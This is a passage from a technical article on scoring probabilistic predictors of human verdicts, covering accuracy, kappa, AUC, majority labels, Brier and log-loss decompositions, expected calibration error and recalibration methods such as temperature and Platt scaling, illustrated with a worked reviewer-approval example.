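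Accuracy is proper only if the guess is the option the model rates most probable, and some fields use a different cutoff. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. They are commonly advised to choose advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%, because missing a cancer is much worse than operating unnecessarily. At that cutoff, ADNEX classified 79% of 894 patients correctly. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to fit the patients better, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the 10% cutoff got worse. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it doesn't reflect the reason for using that cutoff.

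### Probability-weighted accuracy

Some researchers define "error rate" differently, as one minus the average probability that the predictor gave to each verdict. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the common losses in behavioural game theory. This error rate equals the ordinary share of wrong guesses only when the predictor puts all its probability on one option. The average probability it uses is the linear score, which is improper.

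On a contested item, a predictor that states a probability of approval $f$ can expect

$$0.55f + 0.45(1-f) = 0.45 + 0.10f.$$

The true rate of 0.55 earns 0.505, a claim of 0.99 earns 0.549, and complete certainty earns the maximum, 0.55.

d'Eon and colleagues give an example with real-looking data. Ten people play a game, six defect and four cooperate. A model that predicts defection with probability $f$ has an error rate of $0.6 - 0.2f$. Stating the observed 60% gives an error rate of 0.48, and stating 100% gives 0.40, so a model that matches the players perfectly loses to one that says nobody cooperates.

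The same score is also called *mean absolute prediction error*. For a yes-or-no outcome, the absolute gap between prediction and outcome is one minus the probability the model gave to what happened. Van Calster and colleagues classify this score as improper. It is easy to use by mistake because it resembles the Brier score, which differs only in squaring the gap.

### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 76.5% sounds respectable until one learns that reviewers approve 76.5% of everything. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives a starker example, in which 95% of outcomes are positive and a model that always predicts "positive" is 95% accurate. *Cohen's kappa* is the usual correction. It compares the accuracy $a$ with the accuracy $e$ that would result if the guesses and the verdicts kept their overall frequencies but had nothing to do with each other:

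$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The true-rate predictor always guesses "approve", so its chance accuracy is 0.765, the same as its actual accuracy, and its kappa is 0. The slightly wrong predictor guesses "approve" on half the items. Its chance accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.765 + 0.5 \times 0.235 = 0.5$, and its kappa is $(0.715 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.43$.

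The true-rate predictor's probabilities are exactly right, yet its kappa is 0, while the slightly wrong predictor's is 0.43. This happens because kappa depends only on the guesses. Both predictors' probabilities separate clear items from contested ones, but only the slightly wrong predictor's guesses do. If a tester moved the cutoff from 0.5 to the overall approval rate of 0.765, the true-rate predictor would guess "reject" on contested items and its kappa would also be 0.43.

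*Balanced accuracy* behaves similarly. It averages the predictor's accuracy on approvals and its accuracy on rejections. With a cutoff of 0.5, the true-rate predictor scores 0.50 and the slightly wrong one 0.80. Van Calster and colleagues note that balanced accuracy is proper (though not strictly) when the cutoff equals the overall rate of the event, and improper at other cutoffs. A tester who wants to reward predictors for identifying the rarer verdict should at least set the cutoff to the event's overall rate.

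The definition of chance accuracy also varies. Broomell, Budescu and Por (2011), in *Pair-wise comparisons of multiple models*, report a kappa for models of how people choose between two gambles, but fix chance accuracy at 0.5 for every model. One model predicted 84% of choices correctly, which gave it a kappa of 0.68. This version of kappa only rescales accuracy, so it ranks models in the same order as accuracy does. In the worked case, it gives the true-rate predictor 0.53 and the slightly wrong predictor 0.43, whereas the usual formula ranks the slightly wrong predictor higher.

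Another popular alternative, the *F1 score*, depends on which verdict the tester treats as the event of interest. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted events that occurred) and recall (the share of actual events that were predicted). If approval is the event, the true-rate predictor scores 0.87 and the slightly wrong predictor 0.77. If rejection is the event, they score 0 and 0.61. Van Calster and colleagues give this dependence on labelling as one reason to avoid F1, the only one of their 32 measures that failed both their criteria.

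### The area under the ROC curve

A tester can avoid choosing a cutoff by looking only at how the predictor ranks items. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen approved item from the test set a higher probability of approval than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. The ROC curve plots the share of approvals above a cutoff against the share of rejections above it, as the cutoff moves from one to zero.

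In the worked case, about 64% of approvals come from clear items and about 96% of rejections from contested ones. In a random pair of one approval and one rejection, the approval is on a clear item and the rejection on a contested item about 61% of the time, and both the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors rank these pairs correctly. In another 37% of pairs, both verdicts come from the same kind of item, so the predictions tie. Adding half of that 37% to the 61% gives an AUC of 0.80 for both predictors. The overconfident and base-rate predictors each assign the same probability to every item, so every pair ties and their AUC is 0.50.

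AUC thus distinguishes the true-rate predictor from the two constant predictors, which accuracy did not, but it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.91 in a group of patients with 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing the true-rate predictor's probabilities by 100 would likewise leave its AUC at 0.80, but its accuracy would fall to 23.5%.

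Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC alongside a check of calibration, because AUC has a clear meaning and good prediction requires separating cases with different outcomes. They reject the common complaint that AUC is misleading when one outcome is rare. That seems right, because a measure of ranking doesn't also need to measure calibration, as long as the tester reports both.

The table collects the scores so far. The bottom row uses the verdict of a second randomly drawn reviewer as the prediction.

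| Predictor | Accuracy | Average probability given to the verdict | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-rate | 76.5% | 0.733 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Slightly wrong | 71.5% | 0.728 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 76.5% | 0.760 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Base-rate | 76.5% | 0.640 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second reviewer | 73.3% | 0.733 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

### Scoring against the majority

Many test sets have several verdicts per item, and testers often reduce them to the most common one before computing accuracy. In a well-known contest described by Broomell and colleagues, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006) compared 14 models on 260 decision problems by how often each predicted the choice most people made. Broomell and colleagues object that such counts ignore the size of a model's errors, yet researchers sometimes apply them to models that predict quantities.

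The choice of label can greatly change the score of the same predictor. Against single reviewers, the true-rate predictor is right 76.5% of the time and the slightly wrong predictor 71.5%. Against the majority of a five-person panel, the figures are 79.7% and 70.3%. With a 101-person panel, they are about 92% and 58%, and against the majority of all reviewers, they are 100% and 50%. The base-rate predictor, which treats all items alike, also scores 100% against the majority of all reviewers.

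Reducing human verdicts to a majority label discards the size of the majority. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users decide who was at fault. Each conflict had at least 50 verdicts, and the share in the minority varied widely. A majority label would not distinguish a nearly unanimous case from a nearly even one.

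People respond to that lost information. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 participants to judge two of the conflicts each, then showed some of them what share of the forum agreed and disagreed with them. Participants in this group changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgements, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views.

Merging options causes a related problem. Chen and colleagues merged the forum's four verdicts into two, based on whether the person who posted the story was at fault. Suppose 40% of users blame only the other party, 35% blame only the poster and 25% blame everyone. The most common verdict clears the poster, but 60% of users think the poster is at least partly to blame. A predictor that outputs probabilities for all four verdicts can add 35% and 25% to find this majority. If it outputs only the most common of the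 four, it gets the merged verdict wrong, and the error can't be corrected from that output alone.

Majority labels are the correct target when a panel will decide by majority vote, but it is a mistake to report accuracy against them as a measure of how well a model predicts individual people.

### The case for accuracy

Accuracy remains popular partly because it is easy to understand. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* credits it with "ease of communication", and it is easier to grasp that a model was right 715 times out of 1,000 than that its log loss was 0.403. But an accuracy figure means little without the overall approval rate beside it, and it can look more certain than it is. *Postestimation uncertainty in limited dependent variable models*, which concerns models of outcomes such as yes-or-no choices, argues that researchers almost always report the percentage correctly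 predicted in a way that overstates its precision. With 200 verdicts from the worked case, an accuracy of 76.5% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Both problems are easy to fix by reporting the approval rate and the margin of error, so ease of understanding is still a mostly sound reason to use accuracy.

Accuracy also works for predictors that give no probabilities, which matters for automated judges that return only a verdict and for theories that say what people will do without allowing for mistakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown had trouble using likelihood to test Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which each player responds optimally to the others. In 82% of the games in their combined data, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, which makes the likelihood of the data zero. They therefore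 assumed that players sometimes choose at random, and fitted the probability of doing so on their training data.

The same repair would turn a predictor that always answers "approve" into the base-rate predictor, with a log loss of 0.545. The repair requires one extra parameter and some held-out verdicts. d'Eon and colleagues reasonably object that the tester is then no longer evaluating the original model. If people will use only the model's verdicts, accuracy tests those directly.

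Another advantage of accuracy is that no single verdict can ruin a predictor's score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of next-day solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite log loss because at least once the agency gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Yet they were right 72.7% of the time, slightly more often than Trinity College Dublin's, at 72.5%. Someone choosing between the two might well think the infinite penalty absurd.

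That is a reason to use a bounded score, but not necessarily accuracy. The Brier score is also bounded, it is strictly proper, and the Korean forecasts did better on it too (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better). Accuracy limits the penalty for extreme errors, but it can also miss large improvements. Gelman gives the example of a rare disease. Raising a patient's estimated risk from one in a million to one in a thousand could matter a lot in practice, but it doesn't change accuracy, because the top guess is still "healthy".

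Accuracy limits the effect of surprises, but this does not make it better than log loss at telling predictors apart. In the worked case, the expected gap between the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors reaches twice its standard error after about 800 verdicts under both measures. The counts match because the two predictors' probabilities on contested items mirror each other, so their difference in log loss on any verdict is 0.2 times their difference in accuracy. Log loss can separate the true-rate and base-rate predictors with about 33 verdicts, but accuracy could not separate them with a million.

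Real comparisons can have the same problem when models make mostly the same predictions. Broomell and colleagues tested six models on 150 choices between gambles, and all six made the same prediction for 48% of the choices. Two of the models had accuracies of 82% and 79%, but their predictions differed on only about six choices. They suggest comparing each pair of models on the cases where their predictions differ, which at least shows how few cases the comparison rests on. This doesn't help when two models always make the same predictions but assign them different probabilities.

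Perhaps the best argument for accuracy is that testers can compare it with how often people agree with one another. Log loss has no equally simple human benchmark, because people usually give verdicts rather than probabilities. In the worked case, two randomly drawn reviewers agree on 96.1% of clear items and 50.5% of contested ones, or 73.3% overall.

A predictor can beat the agreement rate between two reviewers by approving everything, which gives 76.5% accuracy. A second reviewer sometimes rejects, and when opinion is divided, those rejections often don't match the first reviewer's verdict. Kappa reverses the comparison. Two reviewers have a kappa of 0.26, so the true-rate predictor, at 0, appears worse than a human, and the slightly wrong predictor, at 0.43, appears better. Matching human agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model judges as people do, unless the tester also reports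 how often the model and the people gave each verdict. The highest possible accuracy depends on how much people disagree.

Finally, some systems act only on the most probable verdict. If every wrong guess is equally bad, accuracy measures exactly what their users care about. Log loss could mislead those users, since it favours the slightly wrong predictor over the overconfident one, whose guesses are right more often. A commenter on Gelman's post argues more generally that when the decision is known in advance, it is a waste of effort to improve probabilities that can never change it.

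That argument is valid, but its conditions may seldom hold. Carpenter wrote that in ten years of industrial machine learning he never met a customer who wanted the decision rule that accuracy assumes, because false positives and false negatives were rarely equally bad. This is one person's experience, but reviewers may likewise find it much worse to let a bad program through than to send a good one back. They might then want a second opinion on contested items. The true-rate and overconfident predictors both have an accuracy of 76.5%, but only the true-rate predictor can identify those items.

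## Calibration and how it enters the log-likelihood

The overconfident predictor assigns approval a 99% probability on every item, but reviewers approve only 76.5% of the time. It is poorly calibrated because the probability it assigns to a verdict doesn't match how often that verdict occurs.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines it for a weather forecaster. Take a very long run of forecasts and pick out the days on which the forecaster put the chance of rain close to some value, such as 30%. Then find the share of those days on which it rained. Plotting this share against the stated value, for every value the forecaster uses, gives the forecaster's empirical calibration curve. If the curve is the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated. For a predictor that states a probability of approval $p(X)$ for item $X$, the condition is

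$$\Pr(Y = \text{approve} \mid p(X) = s) = s$$

for every value $s$ that the predictor states.

This definition doesn't require anyone to know the true chance of rain on a particular day. Dawid considers that an advantage, because he doubts that people could agree on which days are alike in every relevant respect. The same difficulty arises with reviewers' verdicts, since most items get only a few.

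Calibration is a weak requirement, however. As Dawid points out, a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day satisfies it. So does the base-rate predictor, which assigns the same probabilities to clear and contested items.

Dawid's main theorem is that forecasters must be certain of turning out well calibrated if their probabilities all follow from one consistent distribution and they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid treats this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and ought to know it. The theorem also means that a tester can't find miscalibration by examining a predictor's probabilities alone, and has to compare them with verdicts.

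### Top option, every option and subgroups

Researchers often check only the probability of the top guess:

$$\Pr\big(Y = \hat{y}(X) \mid \max_y p(y \mid X) = s\big) = s$$

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes this as the most common form of calibration. It is also the only form a tester can check when a model reports a probability only for its top option.

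Errors can cancel in this version. Suppose a predictor assigns an approval probability of 0.7 to half the items and 0.3 to the other half, while the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4. Its top guess always has a probability of 0.7 and is right 80% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, or 70% overall. The predictor passes the test even though every approval probability is ten percentage points too low.

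A stricter version, class-wise calibration, checks the probability of each option separately. When the only options are approve and reject, this is the same as Dawid's condition. With three or more options, an even stricter version requires the whole distribution to be right at once. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a predictor that assigns 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to three options. Among all items with exactly those probabilities, the three options should turn out correct 90%, 7% and 3% of the time. Few items get the same three probabilities, so this is hard to check by counting.

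A tester can also check calibration within subgroups. Dawid's theorem concerns the difference between the average forecast on a set of days and the share of those days on which it rained, and it applies to any set that the tester selects without using the outcome. A forecaster who always states the share of rainy days so far is calibrated overall if that share settles down. But if rain tends to follow rain, these forecasts are too low on the day after a wet day.

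The base-rate predictor fails in the same way, because its probability is too low for clear items and too high for contested ones. The true-rate predictor is calibrated on both kinds of item, but it could still be miscalibrated for particular reviewers. If some reviewers are stricter than others, its probabilities are too high for the strict ones and too low for the rest. As subgroups of items get smaller, being calibrated within each one comes closer to requiring the true approval rate for every item.

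### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram estimates the calibration curve from a finite test set. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each bin becomes one point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of approvals on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal show approval probabilities that are too high, and points above it show probabilities that are too low. Lane advises plotting each point at the bin's average prediction rather than at its midpoint, as some diagrams do, because predictions may cluster at one end of the bin.

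In the worked case, the true-rate predictor has points at (0.98, 0.98) and (0.55, 0.55), both on the diagonal. The slightly wrong predictor has one point on the diagonal and another above it, at (0.45, 0.55). The overconfident predictor has a single point far below the diagonal, at (0.99, 0.765). The base-rate predictor's single point, at (0.765, 0.765), is on the diagonal, but this doesn't show that the predictor is useful.

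Each point on the diagram needs an error bar. With 100 verdicts on contested items, the observed approval rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the slightly wrong predictor's error of ten points is twice the standard error. Detecting the error this way takes about 200 verdicts in total, while comparing the log losses of the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors took about 800. The diagram needs less data because the tester only has to show that the approval rate on contested items is not 45%. To prefer the true-rate predictor on log loss, the tester has to show that the rate is above 50%, which is half as far from the true value of 55%.

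Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Lane describes a variant called the grouping diagram, which splits the items in each bin into two groups whose observed accuracies differ as much as possible. It would expose the base-rate predictor, whose single point would split into one at 98% and one at 55%. To form the groups, the tester needs information about the items that a list of predictions and verdicts may not include.

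### Splitting a proper score

A proper score penalizes miscalibration, but it also penalizes a predictor for failing to separate items that differ. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows how to divide any strictly proper score into parts that measure each of these. The derivation needs only the expected penalty $S(p, q)$ of stating $p$ when the truth is $q$. Write $H(q) = S(q, q)$ for the expected penalty of a truthful predictor, and

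$$d(p, q) = S(p, q) - H(q)$$

for the extra penalty of stating $p$ instead. For the log loss, $H$ is the entropy and $d(p, q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$.

Sort the verdicts by the prediction they received. Let $\pi_p$ be the actual distribution of verdicts among items for which the predictor stated $p$. The average penalty in that group is

$$S(p, \pi_p) = H(\pi_p) + d(p, \pi_p),$$

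and averaging over all the groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,S = \mathbb{E}\,H(\pi_p) + \mathbb{E}\,d(p, \pi_p).$$

Now imagine stating the overall distribution of verdicts, $\bar\pi$, in every group. The expected penalty in one group would be $S(\bar\pi, \pi_p) = H(\pi_p) + d(\bar\pi, \pi_p)$. An expected penalty is a straight-line function of the true probabilities, and the $\pi_p$ average out to $\bar\pi$, so the mean of $S(\bar\pi, \pi_p)$ over the groups is $S(\bar\pi, \bar\pi) = H(\bar\pi)$. Therefore

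$$\mathbb{E}\,H(\pi_p) = H(\bar\pi) - \mathbb{E}\,d(\bar\pi, \pi_p).$$

Substituting this into the earlier equation gives the decomposition:

$$\mathbb{E}\,S = \underbrace{H(\bar\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d(\bar\pi, \pi_p)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d(p, \pi_p)}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the verdicts, so it is the same for every predictor on a given test set. Resolution measures how much approval rates differ between the groups that the predictor separates. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed approval rates in those groups. Bröcker and many meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a perfectly reliable forecast scores zero on it.

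The worked case gives these values for the log loss:

| Predictor | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-rate | 0.545 | 0.152 | 0 | 0.393 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.545 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.403 |
| Overconfident | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 | 1.090 |
| Base-rate | 0.545 | 0 | 0 | 0.545 |

The overconfident predictor's miscalibration matches the uncertainty only by coincidence. The slightly wrong predictor has full resolution because it gives contested items a different probability from clear ones, and resolution does not depend on the exact values of those probabilities.

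Allan Murphy published the Brier version of the decomposition in 1973. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes it out for $K$ bins, where bin $k$ has $n_k$ verdicts, an average prediction $p_k$ and an observed approval rate $\bar{y}_k$, and the overall approval rate is $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y}) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2$$

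Here resolution is the variance of the approval rate across bins. In the worked case, uncertainty is 0.180, and resolution is 0.046 for the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors and zero for the others.

The equation is exact only if all the predictions in a bin are equal. Real predictors rarely give the same number twice, so wide bins mix different predictions and the equation is only approximate. If every prediction gets its own bin, each bin holds one verdict and has an observed approval rate of 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and miscalibration equals the entire score, for any predictor.

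Dimitriadis and colleagues say that researchers have argued about the right form of the terms since Murphy's paper. Their own solution is to recalibrate the predictions on the test set and define miscalibration as the resulting fall in the average score, which makes the terms add up exactly.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the expected loss slightly differently, into miscalibration, the loss from ignoring available information, and the uncertainty that remains when a predictor uses all of it. In the worked case, the remaining uncertainty is 0.393 for every predictor. The base-rate predictor loses another 0.152 by not distinguishing the two kinds of item. The overconfident predictor loses the same 0.152, plus 0.545 from miscalibration. This division is probably more useful for improving a predictor, because it separates the loss that better-chosen probabilities could remove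 from the loss that only better information could remove.

### A lower loss does not mean better calibration

Between its extremes of 0 and 1, the Brier score depends on resolution and uncertainty as well as calibration, although people often read it as a measure of calibration alone. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among the common mistakes in clinical research. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) introduces the score as an influential calibration metric, on which 0 shows perfect calibration and 1 complete miscalibration. This is right at the two extremes, because a score of 0 or 1 requires every prediction to be certain, and all of them to be correct (for 0) or wrong (for 1).

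The base-rate and slightly wrong predictors show why it is a mistake to judge predictors by calibration alone. The base-rate predictor is perfectly calibrated, and the slightly wrong predictor is off by ten percentage points on half the items. Yet the slightly wrong predictor has the lower log loss (0.403 against 0.545) and Brier score (0.139 against 0.180), because its resolution more than makes up for its miscalibration. Even a predictor that stated 0.98 on clear items and 0.20 on contested ones would beat the base-rate predictor on log loss, at 0.542, though not on the Brier score.

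*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that the Brier score assesses discrimination and calibration jointly, and concludes that it can be used only for relative assessment of calibration. Even relative assessment can fail, since the slightly wrong predictor gets a better Brier score than the base-rate predictor despite being worse calibrated. The comparison does work when two predictors have the same resolution, as is usually the case for a predictor before and after a recalibration that keeps its distinct predictions distinct.

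Comparisons across data sets are even less reliable, because uncertainty also differs. Hoessly simulated several prediction problems with different spreads of risk. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.168 on one problem, while predictions with an upward bias of 0.1 had a median of 0.064 on another. The biased predictions scored better because their outcomes were easier to predict.

### Expected calibration error

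A tester who wants a number for calibration alone usually reports the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It summarizes the reliability diagram as the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,p_k - \bar{y}_k\,\big|$$

Papers on models with many options usually apply the formula to the top guess, so that $p_k$ is the average probability given to that guess in the bin and $\bar{y}_k$ is the accuracy in the bin. In the worked case, with a separate bin for each stated value, the ECE is 0 for the true-rate predictor, 0.05 for the slightly wrong one, 0.225 for the overconfident one and 0 for the base-rate one. An ECE of 0.05 means that the stated probabilities are off by five percentage points on average.

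The ECE depends on the choice of bins, however. Suppose a predictor states 0.88 on clear items, which is ten points too low, and 0.65 on contested ones, which is ten points too high. With ten bins of equal width, the two predictions fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.10. With two bins divided at 0.5, both fall in the upper bin. Their average is 0.765, which equals the overall approval rate, so the ECE is 0.

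If a tester uses many narrow bins, some will hold few verdicts and show a gap by chance even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Taking absolute values prevents these gaps from cancelling between bins. A tester can simulate verdicts from the predictor's probabilities to see how large an ECE would arise by chance, which amounts to testing the hypothesis that the predictor is calibrated. Lane warns that a tester with enough real data will always reject that hypothesis, so the size of the error matters more than its statistical significance.

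ECE is also not a proper score. With unlimited data, the true-rate and base-rate predictors both have an ECE of zero, so ECE doesn't reward a predictor for distinguishing between items. With limited data, it can even favour the less informative predictor. Given 100 verdicts on clear items and 100 on contested ones, the expected ECE is about 0.025 for the true-rate predictor and about 0.021 for the base-rate predictor. The base-rate predictor's is lower because it puts all 200 verdicts in one bin, where chance errors partly cancel. Because selecting predictors by ECE alone can reward less informative predictions, it is safer to report ECE with the log loss or the Brier score.

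### Recalibration

If a predictor's probabilities are systematically off, a tester can correct them after training. The usual methods leave the predictor unchanged and use verdicts not used in training to fit a function that adjusts its probabilities.

*Temperature scaling* fits a single number. Most classifiers compute a raw score, or logit, for each option and then convert the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant $T$ before the conversion:

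$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y / T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'} / T}}$$

The probabilities move closer together when $T$ is above 1 and further apart when it is below 1. The tester chooses the $T$ with the lowest log loss on the held-out verdicts. For a reward model, temperature scaling divides the gap between two responses' scores by $T$, which is the same as setting $\lambda = 1/T$ in the quantal response formula. It never changes which option is most probable, so it doesn't change accuracy.

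*Platt scaling* fits two numbers. With two options, let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the stated probability. The recalibrated probability is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Az + B)}}.$$

$A$ stretches or compresses the log-odds, as $1/T$ does, and $B$ shifts them all in one direction.

The shift matters for the slightly wrong predictor, which assigns "approve" a probability of 0.45 on contested items. No temperature can raise that above 0.5, and the best one, about 1.06, hardly changes the predictions. Platt scaling with $A = 0.90$ and $B = 0.38$ keeps 0.98 unchanged and raises 0.45 to 0.55, which gives the true-rate predictor. Accuracy rises from 71.5% to 76.5% because the top guess on contested items changes to "approve".

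*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the recalibrated probability should never fall as the stated probability rises. It sorts the predictions from low to high and computes the observed approval rate for each. Wherever a higher prediction has a lower approval rate than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined rate. Suppose a predictor states 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, and the observed rates are 62%, 58% and 90%. The first two rates are in the wrong order, so both predictions become 0.60, while 0.9 stays at 0.90. Isotonic regression can correct many shapes of distortion, but it needs more verdicts than methods with one or two parameters because it can fit chance patterns.

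None of these methods can make the overconfident predictor as good as the true-rate predictor. Each method computes the new probability from the original one alone, and the overconfident predictor gives every item a probability of 0.99, so every item must get the same new probability. The best single value is the overall approval rate, 0.765, which a temperature of about 3.9 produces. This turns the overconfident predictor into the base-rate predictor and halves its log loss, from 1.090 to 0.545. The remaining gap of 0.152 to the true-rate predictor is due to the overconfident predictor's lack of resolution.

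Bröcker proves the general version. Of all the predictors that one could construct from a given predictor's output, the one that states the observed frequency for each output has the best expected score, whichever strictly proper score the tester uses. Recalibration can therefore remove miscalibration but can't add information about the items. This is also why calibration error can fall sharply while accuracy hardly moves, as Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*

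Dawid also cautions that a forecaster whose overall curve looks good after recalibration may still be miscalibrated on other selections of days. Likewise, the recalibrated overconfident predictor is perfectly calibrated overall but 21.5 percentage points off on both clear and contested items.

### The majority label or the spread of verdicts

To recalibrate or test a predictor, researchers must choose what counts as the outcome. They commonly compute ECE against the majority label for each item, but Baan and colleagues argue that this makes no sense when people disagree.

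Baan and colleagues' argument uses an oracle that predicts exactly what share of people chose each label. Its top guess always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But wherever people disagree, it gives that label a probability below 100%, so by the usual measure it is badly underconfident. Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a data set for which 100 people per item judged whether a statement was definitely correct given some context, definitely incorrect, or neither. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, which was worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task, although RoBERTa's accuracy was only 74%. The items came from a pool that had divided earlier annotators, so the effect is larger than it would be on typical items.

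*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes the same objection with a single item. If people split 62%, 25% and 13% among three labels, a model that correctly assigns the most common label a probability of 0.62 counts as underconfident.

The ranking is even stranger in the worked case, where the majority of all reviewers approves every item, so every majority label is an approval. Against these labels, the overconfident predictor has by far the lowest ECE, 0.01. The true-rate and base-rate predictors both have an ECE of 0.235, and the slightly wrong predictor has 0.285.

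Recalibrating a model to majority labels can worsen its calibration to the true label distribution. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with artificial data in which one group of items has a 70/30 split between two labels. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against majority labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn at random from the true split.

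Recalibrating to majority labels does not always do damage. On ChaosNLI, a larger version of RoBERTa was so overconfident at the start that it helped, cutting the model's ECE against individual people's labels from 27.8% to 10.6%. But recalibrating to individual labels cut it to 2.8%, using only one randomly drawn label per item. One label is enough because the expected log loss on a randomly drawn label equals the log loss against the full distribution of labels, and the noise averages out across items. A developer who has only one label per item can therefore still calibrate to the spread of labels, and a developer who has five should keep all five instead of reducing them to a majority.

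Baan and colleagues go further and want to replace ECE with a comparison on each item. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance between the predicted and observed distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\,p(y \mid x) - \bar\pi(y \mid x)\,\big|$$

Here $\bar\pi(y \mid x)$ is the share of annotators who chose $y$. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE against majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced the model's average distance from the human distribution only from 0.26 to 0.22. Because it is computed separately for each item, this distance also reveals the base-rate predictor's errors, which ECE does not.

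This distance is a proper scoring rule only if the annotators' distribution is known exactly, although Baan and colleagues describe it as proper. With one verdict per item, the distance is one minus the probability given to that verdict, which is the improper linear score again. With five verdicts per item and an approval rate of 55%, a prediction of 0.60 has a lower expected distance than a prediction of 0.55. The problem is small with 100 annotators, as in ChaosNLI, but few data sets have that many. The Brier score avoids the problem by squaring the differences instead of taking their absolute values.

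The right target for calibration depends on what the predictor is for. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for the spread of judgments because persistent disagreement between experts often reflects real ambiguity. The spread is also the right target for predicting the verdict of a randomly drawn reviewer, even if some of the disagreement is plain error, because the next reviewer will make errors too. If a panel will decide by majority vote, its majority verdicts are the right target for calibration, as they are for accuracy. The oracle of Baan and colleagues looked miscalibrated because it gave probabilities for one event and was tested on another. Their result is a reason to test probabilities against the event they describe, rather than to stop measuring calibration when people disagree.

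The spread also depends on who was asked, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one set of votes may combine subgroups with different views.

A predictor could also be calibrated to the correct answer, where one exists. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) examines when a crowd's vote shares are calibrated in this sense. Among questions where 60% of annotators choose a given option, that option should be correct 60% of the time. This isn't guaranteed, because most people can make the same mistake. A predictor can then be calibrated to their answers but badly miscalibrated to the truth.

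### Two meanings of "judge calibration"

Work on automated judges often uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting a judge so that its scores agree better with expert labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a typical procedure under the heading "judge calibration". The judge scores items that experts have already labelled. The developers measure how often its scores match the labels exactly and how far off they are on average, analyse the mismatches, revise the judge's prompt and repeat the process.

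This procedure tunes the judge to agree with people, and it involves no probabilities. A judge can agree with people often and still be poorly calibrated in Dawid's sense. In the worked case, a judge prompted to approve everything agrees with individual reviewers as often as is possible for any judge that sees only the items. If a tester asked this judge about each item many times and took the share of approvals as its probability, that probability would be 1 for every item, and the judge's ECE against the reviewers' verdicts would be 0.235.

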